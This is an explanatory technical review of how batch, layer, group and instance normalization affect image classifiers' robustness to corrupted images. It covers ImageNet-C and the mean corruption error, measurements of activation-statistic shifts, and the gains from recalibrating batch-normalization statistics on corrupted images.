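# Batch, Layer and Group Normalization and the Robustness of Image Classifiers to Corrupted Images

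## Background: normalization layers and the tests of corruption robustness

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled pictures. Their accuracy drops when noise, blur, bad weather or file compression degrades the picture, often when a person would still recognize the object. Corruption robustness is the ability to withstand such degradation. It depends partly on the network's normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network as it processes a picture. Batch normalization (BN), the usual kind in convolutional networks, rescales these numbers for new pictures using averages collected from the training pictures. Those averages may no longer fit if the training pictures were clear and the new ones are foggy.

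### Channels, activations and the reason for normalizing

A convolutional network processes a picture in layers, and each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The layer slides each filter across its input and computes a weighted sum, called an activation, at each position. The activations of one filter form a grid called a channel, which shows roughly where in the picture the filter's pattern occurs. A layer with 64 filters and 56 by 56 channels produces 64 × 56 × 56 = 200,704 activations for every picture. The network then usually applies a simple function to the activations, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and passes the result to the next layer.

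Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of pictures. Each step changes the typical size of the activations, so later layers must keep adjusting to the change. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, named this drift "internal covariate shift" and proposed to hold the mean and variance of each channel steady. They tested the method on Inception, a classifier for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The original network needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. With only batch normalization added, it needed 13.3 million. With a fivefold higher learning rate and several other changes to the training recipe as well, it needed 2.1 million.

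Reduced internal covariate shift is a hypothesized explanation for the measured speed-up in training with batch normalization. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) take no position on this hypothesis in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. They instead use "covariate shift" to mean the change from clean test images to corrupted ones.

### Four ways of normalizing

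Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, wrote the common methods as one computation. Take a batch of $B$ images in a layer with $C$ channels and a grid of $H \times W$ positions, and let $x_{bchw}$ be the activation for image $b$, channel $c$, row $h$ and column $w$. Every method subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift:

$$\hat{x}_{bchw} = \frac{x_{bchw}-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y_{bchw} = \gamma_c\,\hat{x}_{bchw} + \beta_c$$

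The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The methods differ in which activations they average to get $\mu$. The variance $\sigma^2$ is always the average squared deviation from $\mu$ over the same activations. The last column of the table gives the number of these activations for a batch of 32 images in the layer described above.

| Method | Mean | Activations that share one mean and variance | Count in the example |
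|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization (BN) | $\mu_c = \frac{1}{BHW}\sum_{b,h,w} x_{bchw}$ | one channel, all images in the batch, all positions | 100,352 |
| Layer normalization (LN) | $\mu_b = \frac{1}{CHW}\sum_{c,h,w} x_{bchw}$ | one image, all channels, all positions | 200,704 |
| Group normalization (GN), $G$ groups | $\mu_{bg} = \frac{G}{CHW}\sum_{c \in g}\sum_{h,w} x_{bchw}$ | one image, one group of $C/G$ channels, all positions | 6,272 (for $G=32$) |
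| Instance normalization (IN) | $\mu_{bc} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} x_{bchw}$ | one image, one channel, all positions | 3,136 |

Only the BN formula sums over $b$, so the other three methods never mix information between images. GN is the same as LN when it uses a single group, and the same as IN when it uses as many groups as channels.

"Layer normalization" (LN) refers to two slightly different computations. The table gives the version that Wu and He use for convolutional networks. In attention networks, which include vision transformers, LN averages over the entries of one feature vector, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) defines it. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by such a vector, so each patch gets its own mean and variance.

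The scale $\gamma_c$ and shift $\beta_c$ are the affine parameters. Forcing every channel to mean 0 and variance 1 could limit what the layer can represent. The affine parameters remove that limit because the layer returns the activations it received if $\gamma_c$ equals the channel's original standard deviation and $\beta_c$ equals its original mean. The network learns these parameters with its other weights, and they stay fixed after training under all four methods.

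None of the three alternatives to BN came out of work on corrupted images. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, wanted a method for recurrent networks, which read sequences of varying length and would need separate BN statistics for every time step. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2016), in *Instance Normalization*, worked on networks that repaint a photograph in the style of a given artwork. The photograph's contrast should not affect the painting, so IN removes each image's contrast from the activations. This could help a classifier with washed-out pictures, but contrast can also carry information about the class, and IN reduces accuracy on clean ImageNet images. Wu and He trained ResNet-50 with each method and measured validation errors of 23.6% for BN, 24.1% for GN, 25.3% for LN and 28.4% for IN.

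### Batch normalization in training and at test time

A BN layer works differently in its two modes. In training, the layer receives a batch, computes the mean and variance of each channel over that batch, and normalizes with them. The training algorithm takes into account that these statistics depend on the weights; when Ioffe and Szegedy computed them outside the gradient step instead, the model's parameters blew up. In the same pass the layer also updates a running average for later use:

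$$\mu_{\text{run}} \leftarrow \lambda\,\mu_{\text{run}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{run}} \leftarrow \lambda\,\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma^2_{\text{batch}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, a typical setting, each batch contributes a tenth of the new value. The layer stores these running averages but does not normalize with them during training, and gradient descent does not update them.

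At test time the layer stops computing batch statistics and puts the stored values, the frozen statistics, in their place. Mean, variance, scale and shift are now all constants, so the layer reduces to a fixed straight-line function of each activation:

$$y = \frac{\gamma_c}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}+\epsilon}}\;x + \left(\beta_c - \frac{\gamma_c\,\mu_{\text{run}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}+\epsilon}}\right)$$

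Wu and He point out that, strictly speaking, batch normalization does not normalize at test time. Its output before scale and shift has mean 0 and variance 1 only if the test images produce the same activation statistics as the training images.

Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 1, and fog lowers its actual mean to 1 and its actual standard deviation to 0.5. An activation of 1.5 is then high for a foggy image. With $\gamma_c = 1$ and $\beta_c = 0$, normalizing it with the stored statistics gives (1.5 − 2)/1 = −0.5, which a ReLU after the layer sets to zero. Normalizing it with statistics computed on foggy images gives (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = +1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

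Ba and colleagues analysed a related property for a layer of plain weighted sums. If all the inputs of a single case are multiplied by one factor, LN cancels it, because the mean and standard deviation of that case scale by the same factor. BN cancels a factor common to the whole dataset for the same reason, but only if the layer computes its statistics on the rescaled data rather than using frozen ones. Fog and blur do much more than multiply an image by a constant, so this analysis can't determine how the methods compare on real corruptions.

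Ioffe and Szegedy froze the statistics at test time because they wanted "the output to depend only on the input, deterministically". With batch statistics, the label a photograph receives could change with the other photographs in its batch. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, cite the same benefit and add that the stored average removes any effect of the test batch's size. When the batch is a single image, the mean and variance also have to be estimated from the positions in that image alone.

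Frozen statistics could also fit badly because the running average is inaccurate. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, tested this by comparing the running average with statistics recomputed on training images while the weights were held fixed. Thirty epochs into a run with very large batches, ResNet-50 had a validation error of 52.8% with the running average and about 39.4% with recomputed statistics. At the end of the run, the errors were 24.0% and 23.7%. So for a fully trained network with ordinary batch sizes, the frozen statistics fit clean images well, and a misfit on corrupted images comes mostly from the images.

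Ioffe and Szegedy had already suggested that a trained network might generalize to new kinds of data "with just a recomputation of the population means and variances". This procedure, called recalibration, replaces the stored mean and variance, leaves the affine parameters and all other weights unchanged, and needs no labels. Several groups have since reported large gains from it on corrupted images.

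### Why group normalization appeared in 2018

BN's second weakness appears in training, when batches are small. Detection and video models use large inputs, so memory often limits them to one or two images per graphics processor, and standard software computes BN statistics separately on each processor. Wu and He trained ResNet-50 with successively smaller batch sizes and measured the validation error on clean ImageNet images.

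| Training images per processor | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN error (%) | 23.6 | 23.7 | 24.8 | 27.3 | 34.7 |
| GN error (%) | 24.1 | 24.2 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 24.1 |

GN's error hardly changes with batch size because GN does not use the batch in its computation. Some of BN's added error at small batch sizes comes from inaccurate stored averages. Wu and Johnson recomputed these statistics for a network trained on batches of two images, which lowered its error from 35.5% to 32.0%, but most of the added error remained.

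At the usual batch size, BN is still half a percentage point more accurate than GN. Wu and He attribute this to the random variation of batch statistics, which mildly reduces overfitting and which GN lacks. GN was thus a remedy for small training batches, and its steady accuracy in the table was measured only on clean images.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

The standard tests of corruption robustness come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. For ImageNet-C they took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and applied 15 types of corruption by algorithm:

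- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness;
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type of corruption is applied at five levels, from barely noticeable to severe, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images in ten classes.

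The networks under test should not be trained on these corruptions. To let researchers tune their methods, Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied one extra type per category: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation. *AugMix* (2019) averages its CIFAR-10-C error over the 15 main types, while Nado and colleagues evaluate on all 19, so CIFAR-10-C averages from different papers may cover different corruptions.

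All of these images are synthetic. In their survey *Larger is not Better*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) judge the set too narrow to represent the variation of real scenes. They list later additions, including corruptions that respect a scene's three-dimensional layout and a benchmark that blends pairs of corruptions and changes them over time.

### The mean corruption error

The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error (mCE). Let $E_{k,s}$ be the share of images that a network misclassifies under corruption type $k$ at severity $s$. The score divides the network's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and averages the ratios:

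$$\mathrm{CE}_k = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{k,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{k,s}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_k$$

Papers report the result multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100, and lower scores are better. Each model's error is divided by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. Averaged over the severities, AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise and 56.5% of images with changed brightness.

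Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures imply that ResNet-50 misclassifies about 71% of images under Gaussian noise, 32% under changed brightness and 47% under JPEG compression. AlexNet's error rates are 88.6%, 56.5% and 60.7%. Dividing ResNet-50's error rates by AlexNet's gives 0.80, 0.57 and 0.77, and the average, as a percentage, is a score of about 71 for these three types. ResNet-50 scores 76.7 over all 15 types. This score is relative to AlexNet, and ResNet-50's actual error rate on ImageNet-C is 60.8%, based on the 39.2% accuracy that Schneider and colleagues report.

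Accuracy on clean images and mCE measure different things, so they can rank two networks differently. DenseNet-121 has a higher error than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but a better mCE (73.4 against 76.7). SqueezeNet, a network built to be small, is more accurate than AlexNet on clean images but does worse on corrupted ones, with an mCE of 104.4.

mCE and plain accuracy can rank two networks differently on the same corrupted images, because mCE divides by AlexNet's error and so gives more weight to the corruptions that AlexNet handles best. A percentage point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise. If network A has errors of 30% on brightness and 80% on impulse noise, and network B has 38% and 70%, then B has the lower average error (54% against 55%) but A has the lower mCE over the two types (69.9 against 71.5). *CEB Improves Model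 Robustness* (2020) reports both averages for this benchmark, as do Schneider and colleagues, who remark that mCE is only one possible averaging scheme. Among the nine networks that Schneider and colleagues scored both ways before any recalibration, the two rankings agree except for one tie in accuracy, so the weighting matters mainly when two networks are close.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing and so measures how far accuracy falls. On this measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet, so its better mCE comes from its higher clean accuracy. Their results include one direct comparison of BN with no normalization. Adding BN with frozen statistics to VGG-19, which otherwise has no normalization, lowered the clean error from 27.6% to 25.8%, the mCE from 88.9 to 81.6 and the relative mCE from 122.9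 to 111.1.

### One image at a time, or a batch

The original ImageNet-C protocol requires a network to classify each image without using information from other images with the same corruption. Images can still be processed in batches for speed, because a BN network with frozen statistics computes each image's output independently of the rest of the batch.

Schneider and colleagues argue that the rule against adapting to the test images is too strict for many uses. A hospital scanner with unusual settings distorts every image in the same way, and a car's camera records the same sandstorm for many frames. They therefore split the 50,000 images of one corruption type and severity into batches of $n$ and let the network use the whole unlabelled batch before making predictions. They call $n=1$ the ad hoc scenario, $n=8$ partial adaptation and $n=50{,}000$ full adaptation. Nado and colleagues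 formalize a nearly identical setup as the "prediction-time batch setting". The images in a batch are drawn independently from one unknown, shifted distribution, and the network predicts all their labels together, but the score is still averaged over single images. Nado and colleagues justify this setup by noting that large services already group incoming images to use their processors efficiently.

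The choice of protocol strongly affects BN but not GN, LN or IN, which compute the same output for an image whatever else is in the batch. A BN network can take the mean and variance of the corrupted activations from the batch. These statistics describe a corruption such as fog more reliably than those of a single image. At $n=1$ this advantage almost disappears, because with $B=1$ the BN formula in the table above becomes the IN formula, in a network whose weights were not trained with IN. A comparison of recalibrated BN with GN is therefore also a comparison between a method that uses a batch and one that does not, and its result can differ from that of a comparison in which both use one image.

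This form of batch evaluation assumes that every image in the batch has the same corruption at the same severity, and that the classes arrive in random order. A website that classifies uploads from thousands of users may violate the first assumption. The car in the sandstorm satisfies the first but probably violates the second, because consecutive frames show mostly the same objects.

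## Measurements of how corruption changes activations inside the network

Frozen statistics can cause errors only if corruption changes the mean and variance of the activations. Three research groups measured that change in 2020, each with a different metric. A simple model of the change makes their results easier to compare.

### One scale and one offset per channel

The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduce the idea with handwritten digits. In a faded scan, the black background turns grey and the white strokes turn light grey. Multiplying every pixel by one number and adding another makes the scan resemble the training pictures again. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, use the same form for the activations of a channel inside the network:

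$$x' = a\,x + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation for the clean image, and $x'$ is the activation for the corrupted version. The values of $a$ and $b$ are the same for all images and positions but can differ between channels.

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the stored mean and standard deviation, and let $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$ be the normalized clean activation. The weights of the next layer were fitted to $z$ during training. With the corrupted activation, frozen BN computes

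$$\frac{x'-\mu}{\sigma} = a\,z + c, \qquad c = \frac{(a-1)\mu + b}{\sigma},$$

so the next layer receives values with the wrong scale $a$ and the wrong offset $c$. Recalibration measures the new mean, $a\mu+b$, and the new standard deviation, $a\sigma$ (for positive $a$), and with these the error cancels exactly:

$$\frac{x'-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{a(x-\mu)}{a\sigma} = z.$$

The fog example in the previous section is the case $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$, in which corruption halves every activation. The foggy activation of 1.5 would have been 3 in the clean image, which normalizes to 1. Recalibrated BN also returned 1, while frozen BN returned −0.5. Across the channel, frozen BN returns $0.5z - 1$, which is positive only if the clean activation was more than two standard deviations above the mean. If the clean activations follow a bell curve and the affine parameters are $\gamma_c = 1$ and $\beta_c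 = 0$, the share of activations that pass through the following ReLU falls from 50% to about 2%.

Burns and Steinhardt explain intuitively why a corruption might act roughly like this. A filter responds to a pattern, and a corruption can make that pattern common in every image. If green is a sign of a frog and all images turn greener, only a very green image still indicates a frog. Subtracting the new, higher mean corrects for this. The variance changes when a corruption obscures a pattern. Blur weakens edges, so an edge filter's responses move closer to zero. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation brings them back to the range that the next layer was trained on. This amplifies the remaining signal but can't restore edges that the blur has removed.

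### The size of the shift and the error rate

Schneider and colleagues measured how corruption shifts activations in a ResNet-50 trained on clean ImageNet images. They recorded the mean and variance of every BN channel on the clean validation images and under 95 corrupted conditions (19 corruption types at five severities). They updated the statistics of each stage of the network before passing its output to the next.

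To compare clean and corrupted statistics they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. For a single channel with clean statistics $\mu_s, \sigma_s$ and corrupted statistics $\mu_t, \sigma_t$, and after division by the clean variance, its square is

$$\widetilde{W}^2 = \frac{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{\sigma_s^2} + \left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}-1\right)^2.$$

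Without the division, channels with large activations would dominate the result. In the $ax+b$ model the two terms are $c^2$ and $(a-1)^2$, which add up to the average squared difference between the output of frozen BN and the clean value $z$. The fog example gives 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The formula assumes that a mean and a variance describe each channel completely, and ignores correlations between channels. Schneider and colleagues expect that including the correlations would improve the estimate.

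They averaged the distance over all layers and plotted it against the top-1 error, the share of images whose top predicted class is wrong. The error rises with the distance, almost linearly within one family of corruptions. They then tested whether the distance could predict the error on a corruption without labels from that corruption. For each family, they fitted a line to the five severities of the extra corruption type and used it to predict the errors on the family's main types. The table gives the slope of each line, in percentage points of error per unit of distance, and the average size of the prediction error, in percentage points.

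| Family (type used for the fit) | Slope, frozen BN | Slope, recalibrated BN | Prediction error, frozen BN | Prediction error, recalibrated BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (speckle noise) | 24.7 | 18.1 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| Blur (Gaussian blur) | 37.6 | 42.7 | 11.0 | 5.7 |
| Weather (spatter) | 25.8 | 17.8 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Digital (saturation) | 37.2 | 23.4 | 7.0 | 4.1 |

The distance is a usable warning signal within a family, though in all eight cases the line predicts too low an error on average. The increase in error per unit of distance also varies, from about 25 points for speckle noise to 38 for Gaussian blur. The fits are weak evidence because each line rests on five points, and higher severity raises both the distance and the error, so almost any measure of image quality would fit well. Predicting the error for other corruption types is a harder test.

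The columns for recalibrated BN also show how far the $ax+b$ model holds. If corruption only scaled and shifted each channel, a recalibrated network would classify corrupted images as well as clean ones however large the shift, and the slopes would be zero. Instead, recalibration lowers the slopes by between a quarter and somewhat more than a third for noise, weather and digital corruptions, and raises the slope for blur. So corruption also does damage that recalibration doesn't repair, and this damage grows with the measured shift.

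The distance is largest in the early and late downsampling layers of ResNet-50. Downsampling layers are at the start of each of the network's four stages, where the number of channels increases and, from the second stage on, the spatial resolution decreases. Schneider and colleagues repeated the comparison with the unnormalized distance and with the Jeffrey divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, and again found the shift mainly in the first and last layers. They suggest that the early layers respond to superficial changes such as brightness and contrast, and the late layers to more "high-level" changes that can only be corrected there.

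The shift in the late layers is a second sign that the $ax+b$ model is only approximate. If the model held exactly at the first BN layer, recalibrating that layer would restore the clean values, and every later layer would receive the same input as for a clean image. But in the stage-by-stage procedure, the late layers still showed a large shift after the earlier stages' statistics had been updated.

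Corruptions of the same family also shift the statistics in similar ways. Schneider and colleagues mapped the 95 conditions, placing similar sets of statistics close together. Noise, blur and weather corruptions each formed a group, while the digital corruptions were scattered. They suggest this similarity within families may explain why networks trained on images with Gaussian noise also cope better with other kinds of noise.

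### Activations outside the training range

Nado and colleagues plotted the distributions of activations in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They recorded the output of each BN layer before the ReLU, averaged each channel over the positions in the image, and compared training images with corrupted test images. With frozen training statistics, the corrupted images produced activations outside the range seen in training. When BN used statistics from the test batch instead, the activations mostly returned to that range. Nado and colleagues think this matters because training doesn't determine how a layer behaves on kinds of input it never received, so its output on them may be both wrong and confident.

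They tested the idea on the penultimate layer, whose activations $h$ feed the final classification step. They fitted one bell-shaped density $\hat{p}$ to the training activations and another, $\hat{q}$, to the activations of a corrupted test set with $T$ images, and computed the gap

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\hat{q}(h_i)}{\hat{p}(h_i)}.$$

This gap becomes very large when test activations fall where the training density is almost zero. They compared it with the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted class probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes most. With two classes, a network that gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9 scores 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, and one that gives it 0.6 scores 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72.

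Each point in the plot is one corruption type at one severity. The gap was larger at higher severity, and larger gaps were associated with worse Brier scores and a roughly linear drop in accuracy. Of all the variants compared, including networks with other normalization layers, only BN with statistics from the test batch kept the gap small and the Brier score consistently low.

Normalizing each image by itself did not remove the shift in this experiment. Based on the formulas in the previous section, the reason may be that GN subtracts one mean from a whole group of channels, which cancels only a change that all channels in the group share. If noise raises the activations of one channel and lowers those of its neighbour, the difference between them remains. Schneider and colleagues likewise suspect that corrupted images cause a shift in networks without BN, and that this shift is harder to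 correct because the learned weights absorb it. The direct evidence from Nado and colleagues covers one small network on very small images, with only two groups in each GN layer.

Nado and colleagues also compared the covariance matrices of activations in the last two layers. With frozen statistics, the matrices for corrupted images differed clearly from those for training images. Using statistics from the test batch brought them closer, but a visible difference remained. If corruption had changed each channel by exactly $ax+b$, recalibration would have restored the covariances too, apart from the ordinary differences between training and test images. BN rescales each channel separately, so it cannot correct changes in the relations between channels.

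### Style and content

In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to determine whether the statistics stored by batch normalization reflect the objects in the images or the condition of the images. They computed the mean and variance of activations in one randomly chosen layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using batches of clean images and batches with Gaussian noise. They measured the absolute difference between the statistics of two batches and averaged it over 100 measurements. Two batches of different clean images had nearly the same statistics, as did two batches of different noisy images. A clean batch and a noisy batch differed more, even when they contained the same pictures.

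Benz and colleagues conclude that BN statistics mainly describe the style of a batch (its contrast, texture and noise) and depend little on its content. They draw on work on style transfer, the task of redrawing photographs in another style, for which Ulyanov and colleagues developed IN. Researchers in that field had changed the look of generated pictures by adjusting only the means and variances of a network's channels. Burns and Steinhardt describe recalibration similarly, as translating the test images back into the style of the training images. They add that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, so the activations represent much of the texture in an image. A more abstract change, such as a different choice of photographs, might barely change the statistics.

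Under the style reading, correcting normalization layers should help most against corruptions, and recent results outside convolutional networks support this. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compares ways of adapting CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to new test images. Methods that adapt the normalization layers were among the less competitive on natural changes of image source and on fine-grained classes, but they became much stronger on corrupted images. These results fit the style reading, though the paper compares accuracy after adaptation and does not measure activation statistics directly.

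Benz and colleagues' evidence is limited because it comes from one random layer and one type of corruption, and random batches of ImageNet images contain a similar mix of classes. Deep layers respond more to objects than to texture, and Burns and Steinhardt found that changing the mix of classes disrupts recalibration more in deep layers than in shallow ones. Schneider and colleagues measured a large shift in late layers, which also suggests that corruption changes more than "style".

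A second measurement by Benz and colleagues follows individual images through the network. They treated the activations of a clean image and of its noisy copy as two long vectors $u$ and $v$ and computed the cosine similarity

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Under Gaussian noise it fell steadily from severity 1 to severity 5. Once they had re-estimated the BN statistics on noisy images, it was higher at every severity. Halving all activations would leave this measure at exactly 1, so the decline reflects offsets, channels that change by different factors, or distorted patterns. Only the first two fit the $ax+b$ model.

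### Whether images and positions share one shift

The model also assumes that one $a$ and one $b$ serve all images and positions, and averages over a whole test set can't check this. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) does so for language models that accept images. Such a model represents an image as a series of vectors, called tokens, which correspond roughly to places in the image. Let $\delta_{it}$ be the change that corruption causes in token $t$ of image $i$. The analysis divides it into four parts:

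$$\delta_{it} = \mu + (\mu_t-\mu) + (m_i-\mu) + (\delta_{it}-\mu_t-m_i+\mu)$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the average change over all images and tokens, $\mu_t$ is the average at position $t$ over all images, and $m_i$ is the average over the tokens of image $i$. The four parts are therefore a change common to all images and tokens, one specific to a position, one specific to an image, and one specific to a single token. Their squared sizes add up exactly to the total, so each part can be given as a share of it.

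For individual tokens, the shift was largely specific to each token, and a common correction helped little. After averaging over the tokens of each image, however, the shifts of different images were strongly aligned, and their common part accounted for most of their squared size at almost every layer examined in all three models. ResNet-50 also averages over positions before its final classification step, so the averaged result is more relevant to an image classifier. The comparison is loose, because these models are not convolutional networks with BN and the analysis covers only offsets ($b$), with no separate term for scale.

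### Correlation and cause

Error would rise with the size of the shift in activation statistics even if the shift did not cause it, because heavier noise both moves the statistics further and hides more of the object. Schneider and colleagues suggest that a network may instead depend mostly on features that corruption destroys, in which case correcting the means and variances would not help without substantial changes to the weights.

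*Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators* (2026) studies systems in which several vehicles combine what their cameras detect, and computes separate BN statistics for each vehicle. Occlusion, where part of a camera's view is covered, shifts these statistics much as fog does. Under the heaviest occlusion, correcting the shift made results worse for three of the four trained networks, since the correction doesn't restore the hidden part of the scene.

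Schneider and colleagues also tested the reverse case, giving the ResNet-50 batch normalization statistics from corrupted images and testing it on clean ones, which it normally misclassifies about 24% of the time. The error averaged 93.6% with statistics from noisy images, 57.1% with those from blurred images, 46.2% with digital corruptions and 43.7% with weather corruptions. Wrong statistics alone are therefore enough to cause large errors. This experiment does not measure how much of the error on corrupted images comes from the statistics, because those images have also lost information.

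## Experiments that replace the stored statistics of trained networks

Statistics from corrupted images can ruin a network's accuracy on clean ones. Conversely, recalibration gives the network statistics that fit the corrupted images and changes nothing else, which makes it the most direct test of whether frozen statistics cause errors. In ResNet-50, it changes the stored mean and variance of each BN channel, about 53,000 numbers in total, while the roughly 25.6 million trainable parameters keep their trained values. If accuracy on corrupted images then rises, the old statistics must have caused some of the errors.

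Burns and Steinhardt found that recalibration slightly lowered accuracy on clean test images, from 76.1% to 75.6% on ImageNet and from 94.8% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10, so new statistics do not help on all images. Nado and colleagues tested whether the gain on corrupted images depends on information about the particular images in each batch. They computed statistics from only the first batch of each corruption and severity and reused them for all later batches. Performance was only marginally worse than with new statistics for every batch, so the network mainly needs statistics that describe the corruption.

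### From domain adaptation to corrupted images

The method comes from domain adaptation, the problem of using a network trained on one kind of picture for another kind that has no labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) called it Adaptive Batch Normalization, or AdaBN, in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*. They took a network trained on ImageNet and gave it batches of 64 pictures, each batch from either the photo collection Caltech-256 or Bing image search, with the same object classes in both. A linear classifier could tell almost perfectly which source a batch came from, using only the batch's means and variances in one layer. They hypothesized that a network's weights store information about the classes, while its BN statistics store information about the source of the pictures.

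If that is right, replacing the stored statistics should be enough to adapt a network to images from a new source. Li and colleagues tested this method, AdaBN, on Office-31, a set of 4,652 pictures in 31 classes from Amazon, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. They trained on one source and tested on another, for all six ordered pairs. AdaBN raised the average accuracy from 75.5% to 76.7%. It improved accuracy on three pairs, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and lowered it by up to half a point on the other three.

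The AdaBN paper also discusses matching the correlations between channels. This requires inverting a covariance matrix, which is impossible when a batch contains fewer images than the layer has features, so AdaBN corrects each channel separately.

Li and colleagues presented AdaBN at a workshop in 2017 and in a journal article, *Adaptive Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation* (2018). According to Schneider and colleagues, nobody had reported results for it on the popular corruption benchmarks when they began their study. They, Nado and colleagues, and Benz and colleagues concurrently reported such results in 2020. The gains on corrupted images were several times larger than those on Office-31.

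### The procedure

The versions of 2020 share these steps:

1. Take a network trained on clean images and fix its weights and affine parameters.
2. Collect $n$ unlabelled images with the same corruption.
3. Run them through the network, with every BN layer using the statistics of these images. Each later BN layer computes its statistics on activations that the earlier layers have already corrected.
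4. Classify the images with the new statistics.

Nado and colleagues compute the statistics from the same images they are classifying, in the same pass. For each corruption and severity, Benz and colleagues draw 32 random images, store their statistics, and use them to classify the whole test set. Both versions take a few lines of code in common software, because switching only the BN layers back to training mode makes them use batch statistics.

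Schneider and colleagues warn users to shuffle the test set. Test programs usually don't shuffle the images, and if a batch contains mostly one class, its statistics reflect that class as well as the corruption.

They also allow a partial replacement, in which the layer uses a weighted average of the frozen statistics and the new ones. The frozen statistics are weighted as if they came from $N$ images, and the new ones are weighted by the number of images $n$ used to compute them. With $N=0$ the new statistics replace the frozen ones completely. All results below use this setting except those with eight images.

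### Gains on ImageNet-C

The table gives the mCE of ResNet-50 networks that differ only in how they were trained. The values for 32 images come from Benz and colleagues and the others from Schneider and colleagues. In the last column, the standard network uses all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity, and the other networks use 4,096.

| Training | Frozen statistics | 8 images | 32 images | 4,096 or 50,000 images |
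|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 65.0 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Pictures in altered styles | 69.3 | 61.5 | – | 59.5 |
| Adversarial noise | 63.4 | 56.1 | – | 53.6 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | – | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 45.4 |

Replacing the stored statistics raised the standard network's accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7% with all images, and 32 images gave most of that gain, reaching 48.7%. Sample size explains the difference, since both groups started from the same published network and measured the same baseline accuracy with the stored statistics.

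Nado and colleagues reached an mCE of 60.28 in their main ImageNet-C comparison, using batches of 100 images. Schneider and colleagues used 500 times as many images and got a worse score, 62.2, so sample size can't explain the difference. Nado and colleagues used their own ResNet-50, whose different weights give it a different frozen baseline. Subtracting 60.28 from 76.7 would therefore not give their gain from recalibration.

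The result of Burns and Steinhardt is harder to reconcile with the others. They recalibrated the same published ResNet-50 on all test images, and accuracy rose from 38.1% to only 46.9%. Their accuracy is about one point lower than that of Schneider and colleagues before recalibration and almost four points lower after it. The way the statistics are estimated can cause differences of this size. When Burns and Steinhardt estimated them on images with the random cropping and other alterations used in training, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 43.3%, while the same change raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 83.6% to 86.7%.

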